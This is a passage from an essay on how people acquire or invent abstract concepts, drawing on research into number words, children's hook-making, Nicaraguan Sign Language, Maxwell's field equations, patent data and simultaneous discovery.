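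Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum (2013) found some support for this in people's answers to Raven's Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes that psychologists once thought was free of cultural influence. Compared with people born around 1990, those born around 1940 had more trouble matching parts of a pattern that looked different but played the same role. The tumour problem requires a similar match, because the rays play the same role as the soldiers but don't look like them.

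Richard Lynn, a British psychologist, thought better nutrition was the main cause of the rise in IQ scores. He pointed out that infants, who haven't been to school, had improved about as much on developmental tests. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) showed that the same score can mean different things in different generations, so we can't treat the rise as a simple increase in general ability. Flynn could accept their finding more easily than Lynn's, because he also thought people had gained particular skills.

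There is better evidence that school plays a part. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of more able children to stay at school longer, such as studies of laws that raised the leaving age. They estimated that each extra year of education adds 1 to 5 IQ points. This doesn't show that the gain comes from habits of abstraction, though, and several causes may have contributed.

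### Words, and the mental machinery for using them

People also learn abstract concepts outside school. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue that anyone who learns a language gets thousands of them. A word such as "seven" compactly represents something that is awkward to think about without it, and many people developed it over a long time. They write that "very few if any of us" could invent number words, although we learn them easily once they exist.

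Lupyan and colleagues support this with experiments in which people learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and learn rules less well when something interferes with their use of language. Some people who have lost language after a stroke find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. They also point to large language models, which acquired a wide range of abilities by learning to predict text. Lupyan and colleagues predict that a system trained without language would struggle with analogies and other characteristically human kinds of thinking, but nobody has yet cleanly compared systems trained with and without language.

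Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) argued in *Nature* that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than thought. The brain areas that respond to sentences are largely inactive when people do arithmetic or work out what someone believes. Lupyan and colleagues reply that adult brains may process language separately from these tasks even if language helped form the concepts in childhood. In the Tsimane' study with Pitt, Piantadosi and Gibson also concluded that language makes large exact number concepts possible. Both claims can be true if people learn a list of number words through language and can then use it without the rest of language.

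In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn from others some of the mental mechanisms they think with, as well as what they think about. Her clearest example is reading. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a special ability to read it, yet practised readers have a brain region that responds strongly to written words. Heyes thinks that imitation and the ability to understand other people's minds develop in much the same way, from ordinary learning abilities and a strong interest in faces and voices. For example, a baby may learn to copy facial expressions because adults keep copying hers.

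Caldwell (2018), in *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture*, gives three reasons why few people doubt that number systems are cultural: historical records show them developing over generations, they vary between cultures, and learning them takes effort. The case that understanding other minds is cultural is weaker. Some experiments suggest that infants already expect people to act on false beliefs, although other researchers have had trouble replicating several of these experiments. If Heyes is right, people's capacity to learn from culture is itself partly cultural, which makes it harder to compare "the brain" with "the data".

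### What people know without lessons

Elizabeth Spelke, a colleague of Carey's at Harvard, has spent decades studying what infants understand before anyone could have taught them. She calls this "core knowledge", and it includes expectations about objects, people and other agents, approximate number and the layout of space. For example, infants expect a solid object to still exist when it goes behind a screen. *Core Knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) notes that infants can keep track of only about three objects at a time.

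Geometry provides the best evidence that adults can know something abstract without going to school. The Mundurukú of Brazil have few number words, and *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004) found that they failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above 4 or 5. Two years later, Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard and colleagues showed Mundurukú children and adults sets of six pictures and asked them to pick the odd one out. Five might show parallel lines, while the sixth showed lines that would meet. Guessing would be right one time in six, but the Mundurukú were right about two thirds of the time. They did roughly as well as American children, but less well than American adults.

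In 2011, Izard and colleagues asked the Mundurukú about geometric objects that nobody can see, such as straight paths that never end in a perfectly flat world. They showed participants two corners of a triangle and asked for the angle at the third. With the participants' answers, the three angles added up to about 180 degrees, which is correct for a flat surface. Most participants also said that exactly one straight path can pass through a given point without ever meeting another given path.

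This is strong evidence against the idea that people get all their abstract concepts from others. It doesn't show that the geometry is innate, because anyone who walks through a forest has years of experience with paths and corners. The odd-one-out test also shows only that people can detect a property, while Shea's definition of a concept requires that they can think with it. The questions about an endless flat world come closer to testing that. Even core systems may need some support from other people. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who got a first language late had trouble even with the small sets that this research has long treated as independent of language.

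In *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (2017), Spelke proposes that children discover the natural numbers by learning an ordinary language, above all the rules for combining nouns with words such as "some" and "two". She also proposes that counting is less important than two other theories assume, one that exact number evolved and the other, Carey's, that it is a product of culture. The homesigners, who had no such language, fit Spelke's proposal well. The Tsimane' low-counters are a problem for it, because they grew up with a complete language and still lost track within the range of their count list. Spelke could reply that they had the concept and only lacked a way to remember large numbers, as Frank and colleagues said of the Pirahã.

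### What the learner has to do

Even when a concept comes from other people, learners may have to form much of it themselves. A teacher explained to the volunteer at the clinic what a bottleneck was, but hardly anyone explains to a three-year-old that each number is one more than the last. Adults recite the list of number words and count toys with her, and she has to work out the principle that connects the words to the toys. This is more than copying, but it isn't generating a concept in the strict sense, because the people who made the list had already put that principle into it.

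Tetsuro Matsuzawa and his colleagues in Japan spent many years teaching a chimpanzee called Ai to label sets of objects with the numerals 1 to 9. Children learn new numerals faster once they see how the counting list works, but Ai seems to have needed about as much training for each new numeral as for the one before. She had learned the symbols but apparently never inferred that the next numeral means one more. The homesigners, by contrast, understood that adding one object makes a different number, but nobody had given them a list to count with.

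## What people invent when nobody shows them

None of the homesigners seems to have made up a counting list. Young children also seldom invent simple tools, even with everything they need in front of them, though they can copy one at once. This gap between copying and inventing is only indirect evidence that individuals rarely generate new concepts, because a child can invent a tool without forming a new concept.

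### A bucket in a tube

In 2002, researchers at Oxford reported that a crow called Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket out of a tube. Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011) gave children a similar problem in *Making tools isn't child's play*. A bucket with a sticker inside stood at the bottom of a tall, narrow, transparent tube, and the children could keep the sticker if they got it out. They had a straight pipe cleaner, a long piece of string and some small sticks. Most adults bend one end of the pipe cleaner into a hook and catch the bucket's handle with it.

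Only 7% of four- to five-year-olds, 36% of five- to six-year-olds and fewer than half of seven-year-olds bent a pipe cleaner into a hook without help. Beck and colleagues reported that eight-year-olds did about as well as adults, but *Why do Children Lack the Flexibility to Innovate Tools?* (Cutting, Apperly and Beck, 2011) gives the age of reliable success as nine or ten. When children failed, the experimenter bent another pipe cleaner into a hook while they watched. Almost all of them, including three-year-olds, then made their own hook and got the sticker.

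The children who failed knew enough about hooks and pipe cleaners to succeed. When the researchers offered four- to seven-year-olds a hook and a straight pipe cleaner, most picked the hook. A warm-up showing that a pipe cleaner keeps its shape after bending made no difference. Cutting and colleagues tested whether children get stuck on a first idea that has failed, or think they aren't allowed to bend the pipe cleaner, but neither explained most of the failures. They suggest the problem is hard because it is "ill-structured", meaning that children know where the bucket is and where they want it, but have to think of the steps in between.

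*Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?* (Beck, Cutting and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that split the demonstration in two. The first three rows of the table are cumulative.

| Made a hook and got the sticker | Aged 4–5 (28 children) | Aged 5–6 (25 children) |
|---|---|---|
| With no help | 0% | 16% |
| After seeing a finished hook | 32% | 52% |
| After seeing someone bend one | 68% | 76% |
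| With no help, three months later | 71% | 68% |

About a third of the younger children made a hook after seeing only a finished one, so they could work out how to make it once they had the idea. Three months later, about 70% of both groups made a hook without help. The study had no untrained group for comparison, but being three months older can't explain much of the younger group's success, since only 16% of the older group had made a hook at the start.

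The children applied this knowledge fairly narrowly. In a second experiment, five- to six-year-olds nearly always made a hook again when the container had a different shape and colour. But in a third, four- to seven-year-olds who had learned to bend a pipe cleaner didn't make a hook by joining pieces of wooden dowel.

Mark Nielsen and colleagues (2014) gave the hook problem to San children in southern Africa, who get less direct teaching than Western children and make more of their own toys. They rarely made a hook either, so direct teaching and bought toys don't fully explain why children find the problem hard.

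Betty had an advantage over the children, because she had already seen a hook in the tube. Researchers later gave children similar experience by letting them use a ready-made hook first. Most four- to five-year-olds could then make one, according to *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*. The University of Birmingham's *paper explores childrens tool innovation* reports that the researchers concluded the hardest part might be thinking of the solution.

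That makes the hook problem look like the tumour problem. A four-year-old who picks the hook from two tools already knows something about what hooks do, but she doesn't think of a hook when none is in sight. On the four-step scale, she has failed at step three, applying a known concept to a new kind of problem. The experiment doesn't test step four, generating a concept.

Older children do much better. In *It's not who you know*, Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal (2026) gave 256 English children aged 7 to 11 three minutes each, and 82% got the sticker. But only 140 of the 256 (55%) used a simple hook. Another 60 dragged the bucket out with an unmodified pipe cleaner. Cutting and colleagues had excluded the few children who got the sticker without making a tool, which makes sense in a study of toolmaking but slightly undercounts the children who solved the problem.

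### Sticks, nuts and other people's steps

Much younger children can invent uses for a tool already in front of them. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* (Reindl, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes 12 games based on how wild chimpanzees and orangutans use tools. In one game, children dipped a stick into a narrow tube to get paint, much as chimpanzees dip for honey. Fifty British and German children aged two to three and a half each tried four games without a demonstration.

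In 11 of the 12 games, at least eight children used the tool correctly. In the other game, cracking a plastic nut with a clay hammer, only one child in 15 hit the nut and nobody broke it. Across all attempts, children used the tool correctly 66% of the time and won the game 32% of the time. They won 44% of the games based on behaviour that is common among wild apes, but 19% of those based on rarer behaviour. Reindl and colleagues infer that people aren't born with a special gift for using tools.

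*A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* (Neldner, Reindl and colleagues, 2020) tested 74 San children and 77 Australian children aged two to five on the same games. Both groups invented all 12 behaviours, including hammering the nut. The Australian children invented them more often, so a child's surroundings seem to affect how readily they invent without being shown the answer. Most of the games were easier than the hook problem in that the tool needed little or no shaping.

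Preschoolers are also good at combining steps they have seen separately. In *Imitation by combination*, Subiaul, Krajkowski and colleagues (2015) used a box with two compartments, each held shut by a strip of Velcro. One adult showed a child how to remove the strip and open one compartment, and a second adult did the same with the other compartment. Of the children who saw this, 93% opened both compartments, compared with 32% of those who saw no demonstration. In a later experiment, one adult opened the compartments before the other showed how to remove the strips, so the children saw the steps in the wrong order, but 78% still opened both.

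These children had seen every part of the solution but never all of it together. Their results support the sceptics' view that recombining what other people have shown us is much easier than inventing the parts ourselves.

### The zone of latent solutions

The researchers who devised the ape games were testing an idea about what individuals can do without copying. *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) defines a *latent solution* as a behaviour that members of a species can produce without copying how others do it, and the *zone of latent solutions* as the full set of such behaviours.

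Tennie and colleagues use a party game to explain the "zone of latent solutions", the range of behaviours an individual could invent alone. In the usual game, players whisper a sentence along a line until it turns into nonsense. In their variant, players pass only a tap on the shoulder, and a prompter behind each player whispers the same sentence to them. Everyone ends up with nearly the same sentence, although no player passed it on. They think ape culture works like this. A chimpanzee that sees others with nuts and stones may become interested in both, then work out for itself how to crack a nut. People have a zone too, but they can go beyond it because they copy what others do and later generations add to it.

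Miriam Haidle and Oliver Schlaudt (2020) criticised this account. According to *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis* (Bandini, Reeves and colleagues, 2021), they objected that researchers can't explain culture by testing individuals, that no individual is free of social influence, and that social learning involves more than copying. Bandini and colleagues reply that individual behaviour helps to explain group patterns. They say individuals don't have to be free of all social influence, because the theory requires only that an animal can produce the behaviour without copying its form. They add that the theory has always given a large role to kinds of social learning other than copying.

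Experiments with chimpanzees have raised a different problem for the theory. Kathelijne Koops and colleagues (2022) left nuts and stones for wild chimpanzees in Guinea that don't crack nuts, and none started to. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave sanctuary chimpanzees a puzzle that none solved in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each group to solve it, 14 others learned how. Defenders of the theory can point to captive apes that have started cracking nuts without a model, and can say the failures show only that the solution is hard to find. But if no failure, however long, can put a behaviour outside the zone, the theory can't be proved wrong about where the boundary is.

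I think the idea of a fixed zone works less well for people, because what a person can invent unaided depends on what they have already learned from others. A child who hangs up her coat every day has used hooks for years, even if she has never made one. So it makes more sense to ask what a particular person could invent, given what she already knows, than what the species could.

### Finding a rule without being told it

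Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026), in *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, studied how about 140 American and Tsimane' children aged 3 to 13 discover rules. In the first experiment, a child might see an adult put a red ball in the left bin and a blue one in the right, then do the same again. The child then continued the sequence without instructions or feedback. Other sequences varied the number of balls or added a third colour. The children's responses matched the features of the sequence 82% of the time on average.

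To find out whether the children were following rules, the researchers hid one of a child's moves at a time and used a computer to look for a short program that fitted the rest. For example, "repeat: red left, blue right" predicts any missing move in the sequence above. Among children who hadn't yet understood counting, such programs predicted 90% of the hidden moves. For 95 of the 97 children, the programs did better than models that only tracked how often one move followed another. This was also true of the 21 children who had never been to school.

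In the second experiment, Tsimane' children aged 7 to 12 saw rows of coloured shapes with a structure such as ABBA or ABBCCC. They had to make a "sibling" of each row from different shapes, and sometimes a longer one. 45% of their answers exactly matched one the researchers had listed as correct, and most of the others were only one or two changes away. Children with more schooling did better on this task.

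The particular rows were almost certainly new to the children and probably to their culture, but the relations in them probably weren't. People everywhere alternate things and arrange them symmetrically, and Pitt and colleagues concede that children who have shared things out between two people may already know a similar pattern. They answer that a child must work out the structure of a row before she can see that it resembles anything. That is true, but a child who already has the concept of symmetry may find the structure easier to see.

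The children also discovered rules that an adult had put there for them to find. With little help, they did what Ilievski and colleagues call abstraction, which is forming a general schema from instances. But the program model builds every rule from a small stock of operations such as "repeat", so under this model children recombine ideas they already have. Fodor could accept all these results and still deny that the children had formed a new concept.

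Adults find rules hard to discover when they have few examples. Derex and Boyd (2018), in *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, paid people to open a series of virtual safes by dropping four keys into four slots in the right order. The markings on the keys and the safe determined the order by a rule that nobody explained. Each player had 40 attempts and kept getting the same safe until they opened it.

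There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. Someone who knew nothing about the rule but tried the orders one by one would need 12.5 attempts per safe on average, so they would open about three safes in 40 attempts. Yet in the harder version of the game, 28% of the people who played alone never opened a safe. Only 3 of the 40 lone players worked out the rule.

Other people played in groups of four and automatically saw any winning order that a group member had found for a safe they hadn't yet opened. About a third of them worked out the harder rule. Derex and Boyd identified eight people who were the first in their group to do so, and all eight had already seen someone else's lucky guess. In the easier version, lone players who had opened four safes had an 87% chance of knowing the rule, so lone players seem mostly to have lacked examples rather than the ability to see a pattern in them.

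Help from others also made people think less. In the easier version, lone players needed three successes before they were more likely than not to know the rule. Group members needed seven while they were still searching, and 23 once someone was constantly supplying the answers.

### Does a better wheel need a better theory?

People who can copy what works may be able to improve a technology without knowing why it works. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes with a weight on each, and participants tried to make it go faster by sliding the weights in or out.

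Where the weights sit matters because a rolling wheel has to spin as well as move forward. Its acceleration is

a = g sin θ ÷ (1 + I ÷ mr²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ the angle of the slope, m the wheel's mass, r its radius and I its resistance to being spun. If all the mass is at the rim, I = mr² and the wheel accelerates at half of g sin θ. If the mass is all at the hub, I is close to zero and the acceleration doubles, so the wheel covers the same distance in about 71% of the time (1 ÷ √2). But the formula assumes a balanced wheel. An unbalanced one can get an extra push at the start, so the fastest arrangement takes both effects into account.

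Participants worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts. Everyone after the first person saw their predecessor's last two arrangements and how fast each had gone. The wheels got faster along the chains, but people at the end were no better than those at the start at predicting which of two wheels would win. In other chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. This didn't speed up progress, because most theories mentioned only one of the two effects, and people who inherited such a theory explored less.

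In *The elephant in the room* (2020), François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud disagreed with the general view behind this experiment. They argued that technology progresses because of *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out from objects' physical properties what one can do with them. On this view, even copying a tool requires the learner to work out how it functions, and people may understand more than they can put into words. In 2021, Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the wheel experiment and found that people's understanding did improve along with the wheel.

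The two results conflict, perhaps because researchers measured understanding differently. A wheel with four sliding weights is also easy to improve by trial and error, which is less true of an engine. Even if Osiurak and Reynaud are right about technical reasoning, it doesn't follow that people often form new concepts. Someone may see that moving a weight inwards helps without forming a concept of resistance to being spun. Technical reasoning may itself depend on long experience. *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* notes that the ability to make new tools unaided keeps improving until age 16 or 17.

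### A new language in Nicaragua

Children invent new phrases more freely than they invent tools from pipe cleaners. *Where innovations flourish* gives the example of two- and three-year-olds who fill gaps in their vocabulary with phrases such as "I can button it", meaning they can turn something on. Deaf children in Nicaragua went much further and created a language.

Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other, and many communicated with their families by homesign. In 1977, a new school in Managua brought deaf children together. The teachers had little success teaching them Spanish through lip-reading, but the children gestured to each other in the playground and on the bus. Their gestures gradually became a shared system, and the younger children who arrived in the 1980s developed it into a fuller language.

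In *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004), Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek compared 30 signers who had joined this community at different times. They asked the signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a street. Hearing Nicaraguans show the rolling and the descent in a single gesture as they speak, and the earliest signers often did the same. Those who had joined later usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs are more powerful because people can combine them in new ways. Ten signs for ways of moving and four for directions can describe 40 kinds of movement, which would otherwise require 40 different signs.

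Nicaraguan Sign Language is the strongest case of people generating something without a model, because no adult could teach the first children a sign language. They did have some material, including hearing people's gestures and a little Spanish. Later children also had the earlier signers as a model, but they used separate signs far more consistently than those signers did.

It is harder to say how much individuals contributed. A single child can use a language more consistently than the people they learn it from. *When Learners Surpass Their Models*, by Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport (2004), describes Simon, a deaf American boy who learned sign language only from his deaf parents. His parents had learned it late and made many grammatical mistakes, but Simon followed the rules much more consistently. Deaf children who have no sign language also develop regular patterns in their homesign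 that their parents' gestures lack.

But no homesigner has created a full language alone, even over a lifetime. In Nicaragua, creating one took a large group of children who needed to understand each other, followed by younger children who learned from them. Each child may have made many small changes without noticing, and nobody knows who invented the separate signs. The case supports Henrich's view that new ideas come from networks of minds, though the children in this network did more than copy each other.

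The language was also a greater advance in grammar than in concepts, since the earliest signers presumably already knew that rolling and descending are different. It may have affected their thinking later. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that older signers had few signs for thinking and knowing, and were worse than younger ones at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better on the test. If the signs helped, adults were learning an important way of thinking about other people from a language that children had recently made.

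### What a minute's failure can show

Nicaraguan Sign Language took years to develop, whereas most of these experiments gave people a few minutes. A child with a 7% chance of thinking of the hook in any one minute will usually fail a one-minute test. If that chance stayed constant, she would have a 52% chance of success within ten minutes (1 − 0.93¹⁰) and a 99% chance within an hour.

That is probably too optimistic, because people who fail often keep trying the same thing. In Rawlings and colleagues' study, the children who succeeded took 45 seconds on average, but 18% of all the children still failed after three minutes. Needing something for years doesn't guarantee that people will invent it either, since the homesigners handled money but had no reliable way to tally. Nobody has measured how people's chances of success change over days or months, though people outside a laboratory might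 work that long on something that matters to them.

The tasks also required a tool or a rule, which people could find using concepts they already had. None of these experiments met all the requirements for a direct test of concept generation. Such a test would need people who verifiably lacked a concept such as place value, a problem that the concept would help them solve, and plenty of time. It would also have to check whether they could use the concept on other problems, since they might have solved the first one with a trick that worked only there.

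Finally, the experiments usually withheld help that people would look for in ordinary life. Rawlings and colleagues gave the same 256 children a different puzzle box and let them choose whether to watch someone else try it first, and 64% chose to watch. Watching first is a sensible way to save effort, but a child who does so can go a long time without finding out what she could have invented alone.

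## How new concepts arise in science and technology

A new scientific concept may take years to form, much longer than the three minutes for which a psychologist might watch a child. Nersessian (2009), in *Conceptual Change*, points out that researchers who observe working scientists are unlikely to see a new concept emerge, because this happens rarely and usually takes longer than hours or days. She therefore works mainly from notebooks, letters and published papers. These sources cover the years that experiments leave out, but they mostly record successes, so we can learn more from them about how people form new concepts than about how often they fail.

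### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. Suppose a railway planner wants to improve a service.

- In *combinational* creativity, she joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, for example by putting a library in a carriage.
- In *exploratory* creativity, she works within an accepted set of rules, which Boden calls a "conceptual space", to find out what they allow. If trains must leave at fixed times, she might try a thousand timetables and find one that saves ten minutes.
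- In *transformational* creativity, she changes or drops one of the rules. She might abolish fixed departure times and send a train whenever 200 people are waiting, which no timetable could have included.

Boden's example of transformation is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé's idea that benzene is a ring. He dropped the assumption that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, and chemists then spent many years exploring the ring-shaped molecules that this assumption had ruled out.

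Boden thinks that most artists and scientists who produce historically new work do so by exploring, and that even Mozart, or Crick and Watson, had only "relatively rare" moments of transformation. This fits the premise that individuals rarely generate new concepts, but it is her judgement, not a count. Counting would be difficult because, as she concedes, exploring and transforming have no clear boundary, so someone has to judge which changes are fundamental. For example, a timetable planner who lets trains leave on the half-minute changes a rule and makes new timetables possible, but few people would call this a transformation.

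### Maxwell's imaginary machine

The electromagnetic field is a good test of these categories because its history is well documented. Physicists now think of the field as present throughout space, where it stores energy and takes time to pass on a disturbance. In the mid-nineteenth century, many physicists thought instead that magnets and electric charges acted on each other directly across empty space. James Clerk Maxwell developed the newer concept in the 1860s, partly by imagining a machine.

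Maxwell built on other people's ideas and methods. Michael Faraday had pictured lines of force around a magnet, like the curves that iron filings make. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had shown how useful analogies between different parts of physics could be. Maxwell had also studied geometrical methods in Scotland and mathematical physics at Cambridge. Nersessian argues that nobody can understand how he reached his equations without knowing this background, and that differences in background help explain why physicists in France didn't reach them.

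In a paper published in 1861–62, Maxwell supposed that magnetism consists of tiny vortices spinning in a medium that fills space. A spinning vortex gets fatter and shorter, which would explain why lines of force seem to pull along their length and push sideways. But neighbouring vortices that spin the same way would rub against each other. Engineers solve this problem by putting an idle wheel between two gears, so Maxwell put layers of small rolling particles between the vortices and treated the particles' movement as electric current.

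He could then work out what the machine would do. When a current starts, it turns the nearest row of vortices. The next row is still at rest, so the particles between the two rows roll along in the opposite direction to the current. This matches Faraday's finding that starting a current in one wire briefly produces an opposite current in a nearby wire.

Maxwell also argued, partly for mechanical reasons, that the medium had to be somewhat elastic. According to Nappo (2021), in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*, he used this conjecture to add a term to Ampère's law, which relates magnetism to electric current. In modern notation, the law changed from

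∇ × B = μ₀J to ∇ × B = μ₀(J + ε₀ ∂E/∂t),

where ∇ × B describes how the magnetic field circulates around a point, J is the electric current, ∂E/∂t is the rate at which the electric field changes, and μ₀ and ε₀ are constants. The new term means that a changing electric field produces a magnetic field even where no current flows. Faraday had shown that a changing magnetic field produces an electric one. Each can therefore keep regenerating the other, and the result is a wave that travels at 1 ÷ √(μ₀ε₀), or about 300,000 kilometres a second. Maxwell's own figure, from electrical measurements, was within about 1.5% of the best measurement of the speed of light, and he concluded that light was a wave in the same medium.

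The medium in Maxwell's model doesn't exist, and Maxwell himself called the model "imaginary", according to Physics World. Nersessian explains that it could still lead to something true because Maxwell kept only the relations that its wheels and vortices had in common with electromagnetism. Similarly, someone proving a theorem about triangles has to draw a particular triangle but ignores its particular angles. An abstract reprinted by Davies (1999) describes the result as a set of laws for a system that "will not map back" into the mechanical systems used to construct them. By 1865 Maxwell could present his equations without the vortices.

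Maxwell's work fits all three of Boden's categories. He combined idle wheels with electric currents, explored how an elastic medium would behave, and transformed the rules by giving the field laws of its own instead of treating electricity and magnetism as forces between distant objects. The field concept also meets the intermediate standard of newness, because it can't be formed just by combining gears and magnets, and engineers later used it to build radios.

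Historians disagree about how much Maxwell's analogy contributed to the new concept. Nersessian, in *Maxwell and "the Method of Physical Analogy"*, complains that many commentators dismissed it as "merely suggestive". If those commentators are right, the concept came more from mathematics than from the mechanical analogy, but Maxwell still had to produce it.

Even if Einstein only recombined existing ideas, as *Limits to Learning* claims, somebody had to produce Maxwell's equations first, and that is harder to explain as recombination. Maxwell didn't do this alone, but sharing the work among several people doesn't make it copying. Faraday had begun to develop the field concept before him, and Oliver Heaviside later put the equations into their familiar compact form.

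### What patents and papers can count

Patents allow a rough count of how often people form new concepts, which a single famous case can't show. Examiners at the US Patent Office label what is new in each invention with codes, and add a new code when no existing one fits. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, used these codes to study US patents from 1790 to 2010.

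"Invention as a combinatorial process: evidence from US patents" (Youn et al., 2015) found that 77% of patents combined at least two of the codes the patent office uses to classify technologies. About 60% of patents used a combination that had never appeared before, and the other 40% reused an old one. These proportions stayed much the same for two centuries. In the early decades nearly every patent introduced a new code, but after about 1870 new codes became much less common.

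Youn and colleagues don't report how many patents introduced a new code, but their totals imply that at most about 2% did. The list has about 161,000 codes, and the United States had granted roughly 8 million patents by 2010. About 150,000 of the codes were already in use by the late nineteenth century, which leaves about 11,000 for the more than 7 million patents granted since then, or one or two new codes for every thousand patents. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs, so inventors are not about to run out of combinations.

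These figures are good evidence that most patented inventions recombine known technologies, but weaker evidence that new concepts are rare. When examiners add a code, they also apply it to older patents that fit. This makes the past look more inventive than the present, because a technology that examiners recognised in 1990 may count as an invention of 1880, while a recent one may have no code yet.

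A patent's codes can also fail to show how important it is. The patent for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, has 24 codes, 20 of which belong to the same broad class. Youn and colleagues' method therefore classes most of this breakthrough as a combination of closely related technologies. Some of the most useful concepts, such as place value and the electromagnetic field, never appear in the data because they can't be patented.

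In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013) looked for unusual pairs of journals in the reference lists of 17.9 million scientific papers. For each pair, they compared how often papers cited both journals with how often this would happen by chance. A paper that cites two physics journals contains a conventional pair, while one that cites a physics journal and a journal of medieval history probably contains an unusual one. Unusual pairs were rare. Papers that relied mainly on very conventional pairs but also had a few unusual ones were the most likely to become highly cited, at about twice the average rate.

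However, reference lists are a poor guide to whether a paper contains a new concept. A historian who borrows a standard statistical method from physics may cite an unusual pair of journals without forming a new concept. A physicist may form one while citing only physics, or without citing anything. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, for example, has no reference list. Both studies show that recombination is common, but neither provides a way to distinguish routine recombinations from those that, like Maxwell's, produced a concept their parts didn't contain.

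### When several people find the same thing

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently thought of natural selection. In their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases and argued that inventions depend on what a culture already contains, so that once the necessary parts exist, somebody is likely to put them together. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because the others stopped work when they saw the result in print.

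Such cases suggest that available ideas matter more than any particular person. Two people would have been unlikely to discover natural selection within the same two decades if it had required a mind that appears once in a thousand years. Darwin and Wallace had both travelled widely as naturalists, and both had read Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply. If Darwin had died young, biologists would probably still have learned about natural selection from Wallace.

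Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, developed a way to search for simultaneous discoveries. They gave each physics paper a position based on which later papers built on it, then looked for pairs published in the same year whose positions were close together. One pair came from two teams that announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, on 11 November 1974. Of 80 highly cited papers that the search picked out and they checked, 34 (43%) reported a discovery that another team had made independently. Another 30 belonged to sets in which the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. The 43% can't be taken as the share of all discoveries that are simultaneous, because the method selected papers that had a close neighbour.

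In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) claim that researchers can now predict such twin discoveries by measuring the shared culture in which scientists work. Kim and colleagues' method, which they cite, relies on later citations and so identifies twins only afterwards, which doesn't support so strong a claim. Guilbeault and colleagues also describe experiments in which large groups of people invented categories for unfamiliar things. Separate groups arrived at similar categories, which weak shared biases can explain. Two scientists may therefore reach the same idea because they think in similar ways as well as because they have read similar work.

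But simultaneous discovery is also evidence that people can generate concepts. Wallace didn't get natural selection from Darwin, so at least two people generated it. The more often this happens, the more people there must be who can take such a step once they have the right background. This makes individual geniuses easier to replace, but someone still has to work out each new concept.

The fact that several people sometimes make the same discovery independently doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. In 1979 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that chance could explain the pattern. Suppose the number of people who make each discovery within reach varies at random, with an average of one. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random events, 37% of these discoveries will have no discoverer, 37% will have one and 26% will have two or more. Discoveries with two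 discoverers should be three times as common as those with three, and those with three should be four times as common as those with four. Merton's collection contained 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four, so the actual ratios were 3.5 and 3. The fit is fairly good, and in this model more than a third of the discoveries within reach go unmade.

### The collective brain

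Henrich explains invention by the size and connectedness of the group, which he calls a *collective brain*. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he compares two imaginary peoples, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. Each Genius has a 10% chance of working out an invention alone, but has only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a 0.1% chance but has ten friends. In both groups, a person has a 50% chance of learning the invention from a friend who knows it.

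If q is the share of Geniuses who eventually have the invention, then q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5q, which gives q = 18%. For the Butterflies, the corresponding equation is q = 1 − 0.999 × (1 − 0.5q)¹⁰, which gives q = 99.9%. A Butterfly is a hundredth as likely as a Genius to invent it, but over five times as likely to end up with it. This works only because some Butterfly occasionally invents it.

Henrich had published a more detailed model in 2004, to explain why the people of Tasmania had simpler tools than those of mainland Australia. Rising seas cut the island off more than 10,000 years ago, and its people later gave up bone tools and fishing. In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or insight. Average skill then changes each generation by

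Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N).

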